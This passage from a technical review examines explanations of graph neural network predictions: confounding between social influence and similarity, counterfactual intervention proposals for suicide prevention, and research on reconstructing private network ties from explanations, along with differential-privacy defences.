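Chin and Lee tested the method on three GNNs, using threads from Twitter, Weibo and PHEME, a multilingual collection of rumours. They removed the highest-scoring words and counted how often the prediction changed. For methods that score posts, they removed whole posts instead. The table averages their results over the three GNNs.

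| Method | Unit scored | Twitter | Weibo | PHEME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-LRP | Words | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Relevance propagation | Words | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Relevance propagation | Posts | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | Posts | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Grad-CAM | Posts | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Most of the difference came from scoring words instead of posts. Comparing classes helped somewhat on Twitter and PHEME but very little on Weibo, and it made the result worse for one of the Twitter models (0.49 against 0.53). The test also favors CT-LRP, which chooses words partly by removing them and watching the output, just as the test scores them. Removing a given share of the words is also not equivalent to removing the same share of the posts, so the gap between word-level and post-level methods is hard to interpret exactly.

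The models were right about 93% of the time on Weibo, which has two classes, but only 42% on PHEME, which has four. An explanation of a PHEME prediction is therefore usually an explanation of a mistake, which can help show which misleading words the model relies on. However, CT-LRP doesn't explain the role of the thread's structure, so it can't show whether a prediction depended on who replied to whom.

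### "She adopted because Ben did"

An explainer could pass every test of fidelity to a model and still mislead anyone who wants to know how people influence one another. If Ian and Joey both jump from a bridge, the cause could be influence, similarity or shared surroundings, and a model can use all three patterns without distinguishing them.

Suppose half of all people are sporty. Sporty people take up running with probability 0.8 and others with probability 0.2, and 90% of friendships are between people of the same type. Nobody influences anybody. If Ben takes up running, he is sporty with probability 0.8, so Ana is sporty with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.74. Her chance of taking up running is then

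$$0.74\times0.8+0.26\times0.2=0.644$$

If Ben doesn't take it up, the same steps give 0.356. An accurate model given only Ben's behavior will therefore predict 64% if he runs and 36% if he doesn't. The counterfactual explanation "without Ben's running, your score would have been 36%" is true of the model. But if Ben had broken his leg before he could start, Ana's actual chance of taking up running would have been the same.

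The independent cascade model can go wrong in the same way. If an analyst fits it to these records and takes 0.356 as Ana's chance of starting on her own, her tie to Ben would need a probability of 0.45 to bring her chance to 0.644. The calculation of who influenced whom would then be exact for the fitted model, even though Ben had no influence on Ana.

DeepInf states this assumption in its task definition, which excludes outside sources so that only people nearby in the network can influence a decision. Its positive examples are people who acted after their friends did, whatever the reason. Yet the Digg data consist of stories that reached the site's front page, where users could find them without their friends, and the Twitter data come from around the time of a major scientific announcement. People with ties to one another also tend to share exposures that affect what they do, which *Challenges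 to estimating contagion effects from observational data* calls environmental confounding, so DeepInf's high AUCs are not evidence of influence.

Shalizi and Thomas examine a popular way to look for influence in such records, which relies on one-sided friendships. The argument is that if Ana names Ben as a friend but he doesn't name her, influence should run mainly from Ben to Ana, while similarity and shared surroundings should affect both equally. So if Ben's past predicts Ana's future better than Ana's past predicts Ben's future, that looks like influence.

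To test this argument, Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who had a hidden trait and did not influence each other. People tended to befriend those with similar values of the trait, and each named one friend, with a preference for people near the middle of the trait's range. The trait also affected how their behaviour changed over time. In about 77% of 5,000 simulations, the estimated effect was larger in the direction that the argument attributes to influence. This asymmetry arose because the people named as friends differed systematically from those who named them.

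Explanations that cite a person's own attributes have the opposite problem. In another simulation, people chose between two options by coin toss and then repeatedly copied a random friend. The choice had nothing to do with their social type, but friends were usually of the same type. After a few hundred rounds, each option had spread within its own part of the network, so type predicted choice. The explanation "You were shown this because of your age group" could accurately describe a model trained on such data, even though age never affected what anyone wanted.

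### Can anything separate influence from similarity?

An experiment can test whether seeing a friend's posts influences people. Suppose a platform takes people whose friend has started running and randomly hides the friend's posts about it from half of them. Because the split is random, the two groups should be equally sporty on average. In the example without influence, 64% of each group would take up running, so the estimated effect would be zero. Qiu and colleagues cite a large Facebook experiment during the 2010 US congressional elections, which showed that online social influence changed whether people voted. Such experiments give an average effect for one action in one setting, so they can't show whether Ben influenced Ana.

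Without an experiment, the analyst has to make additional assumptions, such as that the data include every characteristic that matters. Shalizi and Thomas discuss a careful study of the adoption of an online service. The study matched users on 46 characteristics and compared those whose friends had adopted the service with those whose friends had not. Matching removes the effect of the recorded characteristics, but if an unrecorded one affects both friendship and adoption, the estimate of influence still includes its effect.

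Another approach is to find a third person who is as similar to Ana as Ben is but could not have influenced her. This person's behaviour can predict Ana's only through similarity, so if Ben's behaviour predicts hers better, the difference is presumably due to influence. Shalizi and Thomas also suggest splitting the network at random many times and testing whether one half's past predicts the other half's future. Because the splits ignore who is friends with whom, similarity between friends should no longer produce a false result. They warn that the test may have very little statistical power, and that it fails if a friend's hidden traits affect people directly.

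A third group of methods builds causal assumptions into the predictor itself. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making*, describe one called CNTPP, a neural point process that estimates how misinformation affects engagement. They adapt part of it to ask how a controversy on Weibo would have developed under a different official response. The difficulty is that officials tend to step in when attention is near its peak and about to fall anyway. If $b$ is an event's natural tendency to fade, $\alpha$ is the strength of that tendency and $\beta$ is the true effect of an announcement, then comparing events with and without one gives

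$$\beta+\alpha\big(\mathbb E[b\mid\text{announcement}]-\mathbb E[b\mid\text{none}]\big)$$

If attention would have fallen by 40 points in the first group and 10 in the second without announcements, and announcements lower it by another 5 in the first group, comparing the two groups gives a difference of 35 points.

To reduce this bias, the model summarises each event's history so that a second network can't easily predict whether officials intervened. Events with and without an intervention then look more alike, which makes the comparison fairer. The adjustment modestly lowered the researchers' measure of how much the summary revealed about interventions, from 0.163 to 0.140. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed to remove confounding by unobserved factors.

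Ren and colleagues also tried to identify which posts triggered which others. On simulated cascades, where the answer was known, 94% of the links the model called causal were causal, and it found 70% of the causal links. On real cascades, they compared the model's answers with human judgements of 290 links, half of which the annotators considered causal. Its F1 score, which combines those two kinds of accuracy, was 0.627, lower than the 0.667 it would have scored by calling every link causal. A different threshold raised the score to 0.675, but they found that threshold using the same 290 links. A model that produces counterfactuals therefore may not identify causes reliably, and on real data there is usually no way to check.

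### From explanations to health programmes

The distinction matters most when someone acts on an explanation. *Generating Intervention Hypotheses using Explainable Explanations on Graphs* (Tian and Srivastava, 2026) turns counterfactual explanations into proposals for preventing suicide. The data cover 241 people and 258 ties in a network of active-duty military personnel. A GNN predicts who is at risk and flags 51 people. For each of them, a method called G2I searches for a few changes that would reverse the prediction, either to the person's own attributes or to the average attributes of their contacts. A second step picks a short list of changes that covers as many of the 51 as possible.

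When G2I could change any attribute, the single most effective change was to a person's race, which reversed 59% of the predictions. Race is not something a treatment can change. Tian and Srivastava treat the result as a sign of disparities that deserve study, and they ran the search again with race, age and other demographic attributes fixed. The most effective change was then to a person's career plan, from some other answer to staying until retirement, which covered 22 people. Becoming satisfied with army life covered another 13. Together, the eight rules covered all 51 people, and the proposals based on them include mandatory career workshops, treatment for depression, and pairing people at risk with career-minded colleagues.

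Holding race fixed makes the proposals feasible, but it doesn't show that they would lower anyone's actual risk. The evidence for career plans, like the evidence for race, is that the model's output changes when the entry changes. People in distress may find it hard to imagine staying in the army for decades. If that is why career plans correlate with risk, a workshop that persuades people to give a different answer would lower their predicted risk but not their actual risk. The proposal about colleagues has the further problem that people may have become friends because they already had similar plans and troubles.

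Some of the rules would be strange advice if an official followed them literally. For four people, the predicted risk falls if they definitely plan to leave the army, which is the reverse of the main recommendation. Another rule changes a satisfied soldier into a dissatisfied one with undecided plans. Tian and Srivastava interpret such contradictions as differences between subgroups, but the contradictions could equally be quirks of a model trained on only 241 people with 48 features. One rule concerns contacts' alcohol-use scores, yet the proposals meant to cover it concern contacts' careers and marriages.

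Tian and Srivastava also argue that career plans and satisfaction are probably genuine correlates of lower risk, not side effects of demographic differences, because these factors appeared in both searches. But both searches examined the same trained model. Fixing race in the second search prevented G2I from proposing changes to race, but it didn't remove the influence of race on what the model had learned about careers.

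The 100% coverage figure has the same limit. It counts predictions that the rules would reverse, and a programme could reach 100% without preventing any suicides. Tian and Srivastava caution that "none of the revealed hypotheses may be causal" and offer the method as a way of choosing what to study. Used that way, the career result would justify a trial that offers counselling to randomly chosen people, keeps ordinary care for everyone, and then measures participants' suicidal thoughts rather than their model scores.

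## What can an explanation reveal about other people?

The suicide-prevention model used attributes of people's contacts, so an explanation of one soldier's score could reveal something about another's drinking. The same problem arises whenever a prediction about one person depends on data about another. Making the explanation more accurate doesn't help, because accurately describing what the model used reveals that data.

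### Explanations that name people

Suppose Ben has missed a payment and Cara hasn't, and the lender's "at least one friend" rule flags Ana. Assume that one user in ten misses payments, independently of the others. If Ana knows the rule, she can infer from the flag alone that the chance Ben has missed a payment is 0.1/0.19, or 53%, up from 10%. An explanation that names Ben raises it to 100%.

An explanation can also reveal something about Cara without mentioning her. If the lender tells Ana that deleting her tie to Ben would remove her flag, Ana can work out that Cara has paid on time, since otherwise the flag would remain.

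The explanation may reveal Ana and Ben's friendship to a loan officer who reads it. *Privacy and Transparency in Graph Machine Learning* (Khosla, 2022) says that explanations that score neighbours leak information more directly, and that they can also help someone infer a hidden attribute. In Khosla's example, a model refuses Bob a loan. If the explanation names several of his friends and a reader knows that they smoke, the reader can reasonably guess that Bob does too, because friends tend to be similar (homophily).

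Explanations can also reveal information about strangers. A counterfactual that adds ties might show Ana that she would have been flagged if she were friends with Dev, which discloses that Dev has missed a payment. An explanation based on training data might attribute a drop in Ana's ticket score to Dev's label. She could then infer that his record was in the training data and that he didn't buy a ticket.

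Replacing names with averages gives little protection when people have few ties. In the military network, people had about two contacts each. A soldier who already knows one contact's alcohol-use score can calculate the other's from the average of the two.

### Ties hidden in scores for attributes

A platform might try to avoid all this by telling each person only how much their own attributes mattered. Olatunji, Funke and colleagues (2022), in *Private Graph Extraction via Feature Explanations*, tested whether that is safe. In their scenario, one department of a company holds users' attributes, and another holds records of who interacts with whom, which it can't share under privacy law. The second department trains a GNN on both datasets and lets the first query it. Each query returns a prediction and a score for how much each attribute mattered. The scores may seem harmless because the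 first department already has the attributes.

They can still reveal ties, and gradients show why. Olatunji and colleagues attacked a two-layer graph convolutional network. In such a model, a change in Ana's attributes affects her own score by passing to herself or a friend in the first layer and back to her in the second. The gradient of person $i$'s score with respect to their own attributes is therefore

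$$g_i=\sum_{j\in N(i)\cup\{i\}}a_{ij}^2\,q_j$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight of a message between $i$ and $j$, and $q_j$ is a list of numbers that depends on how the network's hidden units respond to $j$ and $j$'s friends. In the six-person network, with the message weights given earlier,

$$g_{Ana}=g_{Ben}=\tfrac19q_{Ana}+\tfrac19q_{Ben}+\tfrac1{12}q_{Cara}$$

Ana and Ben get identical gradients for the same class, even if she is 20 and he is 60. Eli's gradient combines the lists for Dev, Eli and Fay, so it will usually look different. Someone who sees only the explanations could guess that Ana and Ben know each other.

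In the simplest attack, the attacker computes the cosine similarity between every two people's explanations and guesses that the most similar pairs have a tie. This requires no attributes, labels or known ties.

A second attack also uses attributes and labels. It builds one graph from the attributes and another from the explanations, treating every possible tie as an adjustable number that starts at the cosine similarity. It then adds the two graphs and trains the result on three tasks: predicting the labels, removing added noise from the attributes, and removing added noise from the explanations. The assumption is that a graph that helps with all three will resemble the real one.

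### How much the attacks recovered

Olatunji and colleagues tried six explainers on three main networks. Two are citation networks, Cora and CoraML, with 1,433 and 300 attributes per paper. The third, Bitcoin, contains trading accounts linked by trust ratings, with eight attributes per account. The table gives the AUC of the similarity attack, along with each explainer's fidelity on Cora.

| Explainer | Fidelity on Cora | AUC, Cora | AUC, CoraML | AUC, Bitcoin |
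|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.23 | 0.984 | 0.890 | 0.681 |
| Gradient times attribute | 0.19 | 0.984 | 0.903 | 0.681 |
| Zorro | 0.89 | 0.871 | 0.806 | 0.427 |
| Zorro with continuous scores | 0.98 | 0.908 | 0.732 | 0.484 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.74 | 0.537 | 0.484 | 0.551 |
| GraphLIME | 0.19 | 0.505 | 0.520 | 0.504 |
| None (similarity of attributes) | – | 0.799 | 0.706 | 0.535 |

The last row matters because papers that cite each other tend to use the same words, so attributes alone already reveal many ties. Gradients added a lot to this on Cora, but GNNExplainer and GraphLIME added nothing. The second attack raised their AUCs to 0.762 and 0.730, still below the AUC for attributes alone.

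The attacker doesn't need everyone's explanations either. With gradients for only 30% of the papers in Cora, the similarity attack had an AUC of 0.881 and the second attack 0.916.

Results on the Bitcoin network were weak. The second attack reached 0.700 with gradients, but this fell to 0.563 when the researchers tested each trained attack on all ten of their test sets instead of one. Olatunji and colleagues attribute the weakness partly to the small number of attributes and partly to linked accounts having little in common. The second reason seems more important, because gradients gave an AUC of 0.861 on a credit network with only 13 attributes. But that network is an unusually easy target because it links people with similar spending and payments, so an attack that looks for similar people comes close to applying the rule that created the links.

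### Do the least useful explanations leak the most?

Olatunji and colleagues describe gradients as the worst case because they leaked the most and had low fidelity, meaning they matched the model's behaviour poorly. But low fidelity doesn't cause leakage. GraphLIME had the same fidelity as one of the gradient methods and leaked almost nothing, and among the four methods not based on gradients, the more faithful ones leaked more on Cora.

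The explainers that leaked little also provided little information. GNNExplainer spread its scores so evenly over Cora's attributes that their entropy was 7.27, the maximum possible for 1,433 attributes, so its explanations were nearly the same for every node. GraphLIME instead concentrated its scores on two or three attributes, which Olatunji and colleagues consider too few to be informative.

The gradients may also have been more useful than the table suggests. The fidelity measure comes from Funke and colleagues, whose tests showed that a gradient method's score depends heavily on how its weights are turned into a list. A platform that withheld gradients because of their low fidelity scores could lose a useful explanation.

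### From test pairs to a whole network

Olatunji and colleagues measured the AUC of 0.984 on equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. In Cora, only about one in 675 possible pairs is linked (5,429 of 3,665,278), so the high AUC does not necessarily mean that the attacker could reconstruct the network.

Suppose a hypothetical attack finds 90% of the edges and mislabels 5% of the unlinked pairs as edges. In a test with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs, 95% of the pairs it names would be real edges. On the whole of Cora, it would name about 4,900 real edges and 183,000 false ones, so only 2.6% would be real. For half of its guesses to be right, it could mislabel only about one unlinked pair in 750. The attacker can raise the share of correct guesses by naming only the most similar pairs, but would then miss more edges, and an AUC doesn't show how well this would work.

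Song, Kabir and Mehnaz (2023), in *GNNBleed*, identify a further problem with such tests. Most randomly chosen pairs are far apart in the network and easy to rule out. A random sample contains few hard cases like Ana and Dev, who have a friend in common but no tie.

Base rates offer less protection when the attacker has a particular pair in mind. With the same error rates, a positive result multiplies the odds of a tie by 0.9/0.05, or 18. If an employer already thinks there is a 20% chance that an employee knows a certain journalist, the odds rise from 1:4 to 4.5:1, a probability of 82%. The true figure would probably be lower, because people who plausibly know each other are more likely to have similar explanations even without a tie. If the attack wrongly named 30% of such pairs without a tie, the probability would rise only to 43%. Even so, the employer might act on it, and a wrong guess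 could harm the employee as much as a right one.

The employer would need to see both people's explanations. If users receive only their own, they would have to pool them, or someone would have to break into their accounts. The attack is more realistic for a business customer or another department that can query the model about many people. But if explanations name friends, Ana needs only her own to learn about Ben.

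### What predictions reveal without explanations

Some of this leakage would occur even without explanations. *Stealing Links from Graph Neural Networks* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2020) introduced attacks that infer whether two people are connected by comparing the model's predictions for them. A GNN mixes the data of connected people, so their predicted probabilities tend to be similar. The comparison achieved an AUC of 0.959 on Citeseer, another citation network, but only 0.635 on ENZYMES, a chemical one.

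He and colleagues' method reaches an AUC of 0.942 on Cora if the attacker can practise on a different network. Olatunji and colleagues compared their attacks with a weaker version of it, which reached only 0.795. The stronger result suggests that gradients add less to what predictions already reveal than that comparison implies, although the two studies trained their models differently. Both studies used balanced test pairs.

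Later work supports the basic finding. *Link Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) reports that attacks using only a model's predictions remained effective against three types of GNN. *LinkThief* (2024) found that similarity-based attacks classified most of the tested pairs on Twitch and Facebook correctly, but missed some ties and predicted others that didn't exist.

Wu, Long and colleagues (2021), in *LinkTeller*, measured influence instead of similarity. Their attacker submits people's attributes to the model, receives predictions, then scales up one person's attributes slightly and observes whose predictions change. The influence of person $v$ on person $u$ is

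$$I_{vu}=\left\|\frac{P_u(X')-P_u(X)}{\Delta}\right\|$$

where $P_u$ is the prediction for $u$, $X$ holds everyone's attributes, and $X'$ is the same except that $v$'s are multiplied by $1+\Delta$. The attacker guesses that the pairs with the most influence have a tie. In the earlier example of averaging over neighbours, where only Dev runs marathons, his influence after two rounds is 11/36 on Eli and on Fay, 1/8 on Cara, and 1/12 on Ana and on Ben. The three largest values correctly identify his friends.

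Wu and colleagues trained a model on Spanish users of the streaming site Twitch, where ties are mutual friendships, and attacked its predictions for users in other countries. They considered all pairs among 500 randomly chosen users, so their results already reflect how rare ties are. When the attacker knew roughly how many ties to expect, 72% of the pairs named were real ties among Russian users and 84% among French users, and the attack found about 78% of the ties in both countries. When the attacker named a quarter as many pairs, those shares rose to 95% and 97%. Comparing predictions found essentially no ties in this test. The attack was much weaker on well-connected nodes in a Flickr network of images, where only 15% of the pairs named were real ties even when the attacker named few.

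These results are better evidence than the tests of explanations that the privacy of real friendships is at risk. The LinkTeller attacker has to probe the model to learn how much one person's data affects another's prediction, but an explanation that scores Ana's friends gives much the same information without any probing.

LinkTeller requires an attacker who can change other people's attributes. Song and colleagues studied an attacker who can't do this and can't see the predictions for the people of interest. This attacker creates accounts, links them to those people, and watches how changes to one account affect the predictions for another. The attack's F1 score was at least 0.8 on networks that didn't otherwise change, including ones from Twitch and LastFM.

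In real social networks, other people keep adding ties while the attacker is watching. In *GRID*, Lou, Yuan and colleagues (2025) explain how this can mislead an influence attack. If a stranger follows Ana during the attack, the new tie changes the predictions, and the attacker may mistake that change for evidence that Ana knows Ben. Song and colleagues designed their attack for changing networks and report F1 scores of 0.8 in the best case, compared with about 0.2 for earlier methods.

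### Copying the model

Explanations can also help someone copy the model itself. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, consider an attacker who submits graphs to a model and receives a prediction for each, plus a score for every node. The attacker trains a copy to reproduce the predictions and to rank the nodes in the same order. For two nodes $i$ and $j$ in a graph, the ranking part of the training loss is

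$$-r_{ij}\log\sigma(E'_i-E'_j)-(1-r_{ij})\log\big(1-\sigma(E'_i-E'_j)\big)$$

where $r_{ij}$ is 1 if the original model's explanation ranks $i$ above $j$ and 0 otherwise, $E'$ is the copy's score for a node, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Ranks work better than raw scores for this purpose because different explainers use different scales.

The attacker also uses the explanations to create extra training data. The attacker removes or rewires nodes with low scores and assumes that the prediction stays the same, which saves a query. That assumption is safe only if the explanation is sufficient. On networks of atoms in molecules, the method copied models better than methods that ignored the explanations.

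A model of molecules is easier to copy than a model of a social network, because an attacker querying a molecular model supplies the whole graph each time. A lender's model uses a private graph that the attacker never sees, and a copy of its rule would not contain Ana's list of friends. But someone who knows the rule can learn more from the model's predictions. Only because Ana knew how the lender used missed payments could she infer from her flag that Ben or Cara had probably missed one.

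### Friend suggestions, communities and cascades

None of the six networks in Olatunji and colleagues' tests records friendships. The closest are the credit network, which links people with similar spending, and the Bitcoin network, which records traders' ratings of each other. The Twitch, Facebook and LastFM tests do cover social networks, but those attacks used predictions without explanations. Olatunji and colleagues also tested only models that classify nodes, so their results don't show how much an explanation would reveal in link prediction, community detection or models of influence.

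In link prediction, explanations can leak information without an attack. If a platform explains a suggestion to Ana with "You know Cara, and Cara knows Dev", it discloses Cara's friendship with Dev. If it gives a reason like this for every suggestion, Ana can collect them and reconstruct much of Cara's friend list, even if Cara has hidden it. Every entry would be correct as long as the platform cites only real ties, so the base rates that weaken a similarity attack would not protect Cara.

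An explanation of why someone was assigned to a community can disclose other people's membership as well as their ties. Telling Cara that the algorithm would no longer place her in a political group if she dropped Ana and Ben implies that it places them in that group too. An explanation of a cascade prediction can disclose a prediction about someone else's behaviour. If Ana is told "Ben is likely to pass this on to you", she may take it as a fact about Ben's opinions, even if the model is wrong.

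## Can explanations be released without exposing private links?

An accurate explanation reveals some of the data behind a prediction, so a platform that wants to protect its users' links has to release a less accurate one. Differential privacy is the usual way to measure how much protection the loss of accuracy provides. Researchers have applied it to people's attributes, to the network, to the finished explanation and to the choice of explanation, with very different results.

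### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as an explainer that adds noise, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

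The guarantee depends on what counts as a record. If a record is one edge, $D$ and $D'$ could be the same network with and without the tie between Ana and Ben. If it is one person, $D'$ lacks Ben, along with his attributes, his label and all his ties. The person-level guarantee is much stricter. An edge-level guarantee of $\varepsilon$ protects Cara's three ties together only at $3\varepsilon$, and it doesn't protect her attributes.

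The number $\varepsilon$, called the budget, limits how much the output can shift someone's odds that the record is in the data. In the earlier example, an employer thinks there is a 20% chance that an employee knows a certain journalist.

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest factor by which the odds can shift | Highest the 20% can go |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 22% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 5 | 148 | 97% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.9% |

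These are upper limits, and a particular release may reveal far less. But a budget of 5 or 8 promises very little by itself.

Randomised response is the simplest private procedure. When asked whether two people are friends, the system answers truthfully with probability $e^\varepsilon/(e^\varepsilon+1)$ and falsely otherwise. At $\varepsilon=1$, 73% of answers are true. Budgets add up, so ten such independent answers to the same question have a combined budget of 10, and the asker can take a majority vote to get a more reliable answer. Some procedures, including those that add Gaussian noise, satisfy a slightly weaker guarantee, which allows a small extra probability $\delta$.

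Differential privacy covers only what a tie itself adds to the output. If Ana and Ben went to the same small school, an observer may guess that they are friends, using data that would look the same if they weren't. Differential privacy doesn't prevent such guesses, which are often right in networks with strong homophily.

### Noise on attributes and labels

A platform might add noise to its users' attributes and labels but keep the explanations exact, so that auditors can rely on them. Sahoo, Joshi and Mishra (2025) tested this arrangement in *ReconXF*. In their scenario, a model labels users as spreaders of misinformation, and outside researchers receive the noisy attributes and labels with exact scores for how much each attribute mattered. The attacker cannot access the network or the model.

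Their attack extends the one by Olatunji and colleagues that builds one graph from attributes and another from explanations. It corrects for the average distortion from the noise and averages attributes over several steps of the guessed network so that errors partly cancel. It also adds noise to its own predicted labels before comparing them with the noisy labels.

The budgets were very strict, at 0.01 each for attributes and labels. On the Cora citation network, an attack without explanations fell from an AUC of 0.720 to 0.525, which is close to guessing. With gradient explanations, the new attack reached 0.944, and a version that ignored the attributes reached 0.959. With GraphLIME's explanations, both versions scored about 0.56. With gradients, the attack scored higher on CiteSeer (0.982) but lower on the other three networks, including about 0.51 on the largest.

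Most of the success on Cora came from the explanations rather than the new techniques, since the older attack still reached 0.910. The simple similarity attack on gradients uses no attributes, so noise on attributes can't weaken it. The noise protected attributes and labels, as intended, but the exact explanations still revealed the ties.

### Noise on the network

Another option is to add noise to the network once and run the explainer on the noisy copy. If the model wasn't trained on the real ties, the explanations reveal no more about a tie than the copy does, no matter how many explanations the platform releases. The drawback is that they explain predictions made on the noisy network rather than the real one.

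Social networks are sparse, which makes this worse. On Cora, randomised response at $\varepsilon=5$ flips only one pair in 149, but that creates about 24,500 false ties, more than four times the number of real ones. At $\varepsilon=1$, it creates nearly a million false ties.

In *Where Privacy Belongs*, Yao and Zhao (2026) measured how much the noise damaged counterfactual explanations on Cora and CiteSeer at a budget of 7.2. They report that it altered 60–92% of the predictions they wanted to explain, and 23–37% of the counterfactuals worked on the noisy network but not on the real one. In the lender's case, the noisy network might link Ana to a stranger who has missed a payment, and the change suggested to her would then involve ending a friendship that doesn't exist.

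The full results include milder cases. In the table, "ordinary" nodes were chosen at random, and "borderline" nodes are those for which the model scored two classes almost equally.

| Nodes | Gaussian noise: altered predictions | Gaussian noise: false counterfactuals | Randomised response: altered predictions | Randomised response: false counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, ordinary | 81% | 33% | 6% | 2% |
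| Cora, borderline | 73% | 33% | 60% | 37% |
| CiteSeer, ordinary | 92% | 31% | 19% | 10% |
| CiteSeer, borderline | 70% | 27% | 50% | 27% |

On Cora, randomised response did little harm to explanations for ordinary nodes but much more to those for borderline nodes. The borderline cases matter most here, because a person who narrowly missed a loan has the most use for a counterfactual. The percentages are rough, since each row is based on only 30 or 48 nodes.

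Training the model with differential privacy doesn't solve the problem either, because the explainer still uses the real links when it runs. Yao and Zhao therefore argue that the explanation needs its own privacy budget.

### Noise on the finished explanation

If the platform explains the real prediction first and adds noise afterwards, the explanation at least starts out correct. Olatunji and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind for Zorro, whose explanations mark each attribute as selected (1) or not (0). It applies randomised response to every entry $E_i$:

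$$\Pr(E'_i=1)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{e^\varepsilon}{e^\varepsilon+1} & \text{if } E_i=1\\[2ex] \dfrac{1}{e^\varepsilon+1} & \text{if } E_i=0\end{cases}$$

The privacy budgets of an explanation's entries add up, so $d$ entries with a budget of $\varepsilon$ each have a total budget of $d\varepsilon$. Cora has 1,433 attributes, so a budget of 0.0001 per entry gives a total of about 0.14. At that setting, the similarity attack's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.56, while fidelity fell only from 0.89 to 0.84.

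This protection made the explanations much less useful. Their entropy rose from 1.83 to 5.91, which is equivalent to going from a list of about six attributes to one of about 370. A list that long can still preserve the prediction, but it doesn't show which six attributes mattered.

The reported figures also don't match the formula. At a budget of 0.0001 per entry, each entry is almost as likely to be flipped as kept, so about half of the selected attributes should remain. Olatunji and colleagues report that 75% did. That figure and the length of the lists are both consistent with flipping a quarter of the entries. If that is what the tests used, the budget was $\ln 3$, or 1.1, per entry and about 1,574 per explanation. The defence did weaken the similarity attack, but the experiment may not show what a budget of 0.14 per explanation achieves.

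The similarity attack also makes no allowance for noise. PRIVX, which Sahoo, Shivottam and Mishra (2026), in *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations*, introduced, does. It targets explanations in which each person's scores carry Gaussian noise with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\Delta$, the sensitivity, is the most that a change of one record can move the scores. With their $\delta$ of one in 100,000, $\sigma$ is about as large as $\Delta$ when $\varepsilon$ is 5 and about 48 times as large when it is 0.1.

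PRIVX uses a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators. A neural network learns to remove noise in small steps. It starts from a random graph and uses the noisy explanations to produce a cleaner graph at each step. The attacker needs to know roughly how much noise the platform added, but a 30% error in the estimated budget made almost no difference.

On Cora, with GNNExplainer and a budget of 5, PRIVX recovered ties with an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.473 for the similarity attack. It scored above 0.7 on five of seven networks and fell close to chance only at a budget of 0.1. However, the diffusion model has to train on parts of a network whose ties are known, and the experiments took those parts from the network under attack. A real attacker would need to know some of the ties already or have a similar network to train on.

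The explanations may not have been the main source of the leak either. When the researchers gave the same kind of diffusion model noisy attributes and no explanations, it scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on Cora. Noisy explanations might therefore add little in the setting Olatunji and colleagues studied, where the attacker already has the exact attributes.

### What does the budget cover?

An AUC of 0.836 is consistent with differential privacy. A privacy budget of 5 allows the odds to shift by a factor of 148, and some of the correct guesses may rest on homophily, which the guarantee doesn't cover. It is also unclear whether the noise guaranteed a budget of 5 for ties.

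Sahoo and colleagues never give a value for $\Delta$. Doubling $\Delta$ has the same effect on the noise as halving $\varepsilon$, so their advice to keep the budget at or below 0.5 doesn't apply to a system that sets $\Delta$ differently. They also add the noise person by person, although one tie can affect many people's explanations. In the six-person network, a two-layer model's prediction for anyone can depend on the tie between Cara and Dev. Even if each explanation has a budget of 5 for that tie, all six together have a budget of 30.

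Yao and Zhao measured the gap for a common way of protecting counterfactuals, in which the platform adds Gaussian noise to the explainer's score for each tie. The method's stated privacy budget of 7.2 depends on the assumption that removing one tie from the network changes any score by at most 1. To test this assumption, they removed single ties and reran the explainer from scratch.

In 8–9% of cases, the search reached a different solution. A single score changed by as much as 10.3, and the whole list of scores moved by a distance of up to 104.6 on Cora and 35.5 on CiteSeer. Multiplying these distances by 7.2 gives privacy budgets of about 753 and 256 for the complete explanation, which are too large to offer any protection in practice.

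Over 90% of removals left the explanation unchanged, so an attacker with full knowledge had a mean AUC of only 0.54. Reporting only the mean would have hidden the worst case, in which the AUC was 1.0 and the tie was completely exposed. The guarantee of differential privacy covers the worst case because a low average does not protect the person whose tie leaks.

### Which explainers leak the most?

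Olatunji and colleagues found that gradients leaked the most and that GNNExplainer and GraphLIME leaked almost nothing. Sahoo and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion for networks with homophily and recommended gradients there. The table gives the AUCs on Cora. The noisy explanations have a budget of 5. GraphSAGE is another common type of GNN.

| Explainer | Exact scores, similarity attack | Exact scores, ReconXF | Noisy scores, PRIVX on a graph convolutional network | Noisy scores, PRIVX on GraphSAGE |
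|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.984 | 0.944 | 0.736 | 0.670 |
| GraphLIME | 0.505 | 0.558 | 0.717 | 0.705 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.537 | – | 0.836 | 0.774 |

Noise explains part of the reversal. It hides small differences first, and Sahoo and colleagues argue that GNNExplainer and GraphLIME are less affected because they pool information from a whole neighbourhood. The score for gradients fell from 0.984 to 0.736.

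But noise can't explain why the scores rose for the other two explainers, because a noisy explanation can't contain more information about ties than the exact one. The rise must come from the attack or from differences in the models. PRIVX may detect patterns that a similarity measure misses, or rely on what it learned from the known parts of the network. Either way, the low scores for GNNExplainer in the earlier study show that one simple attack failed, which is weak evidence that its explanations are safe.

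The theory behind the new ranking also assumes that a person's gradient is independent of their neighbours, which is false for a graph convolutional network. The claim that GraphLIME leaks more than gradients fails for graph convolutional networks on all three small citation networks, where it holds only for GraphSAGE. On a film network with little homophily, gradients leaked far more than GNNExplainer with one type of model (0.819 against 0.483) and about as much with the other.

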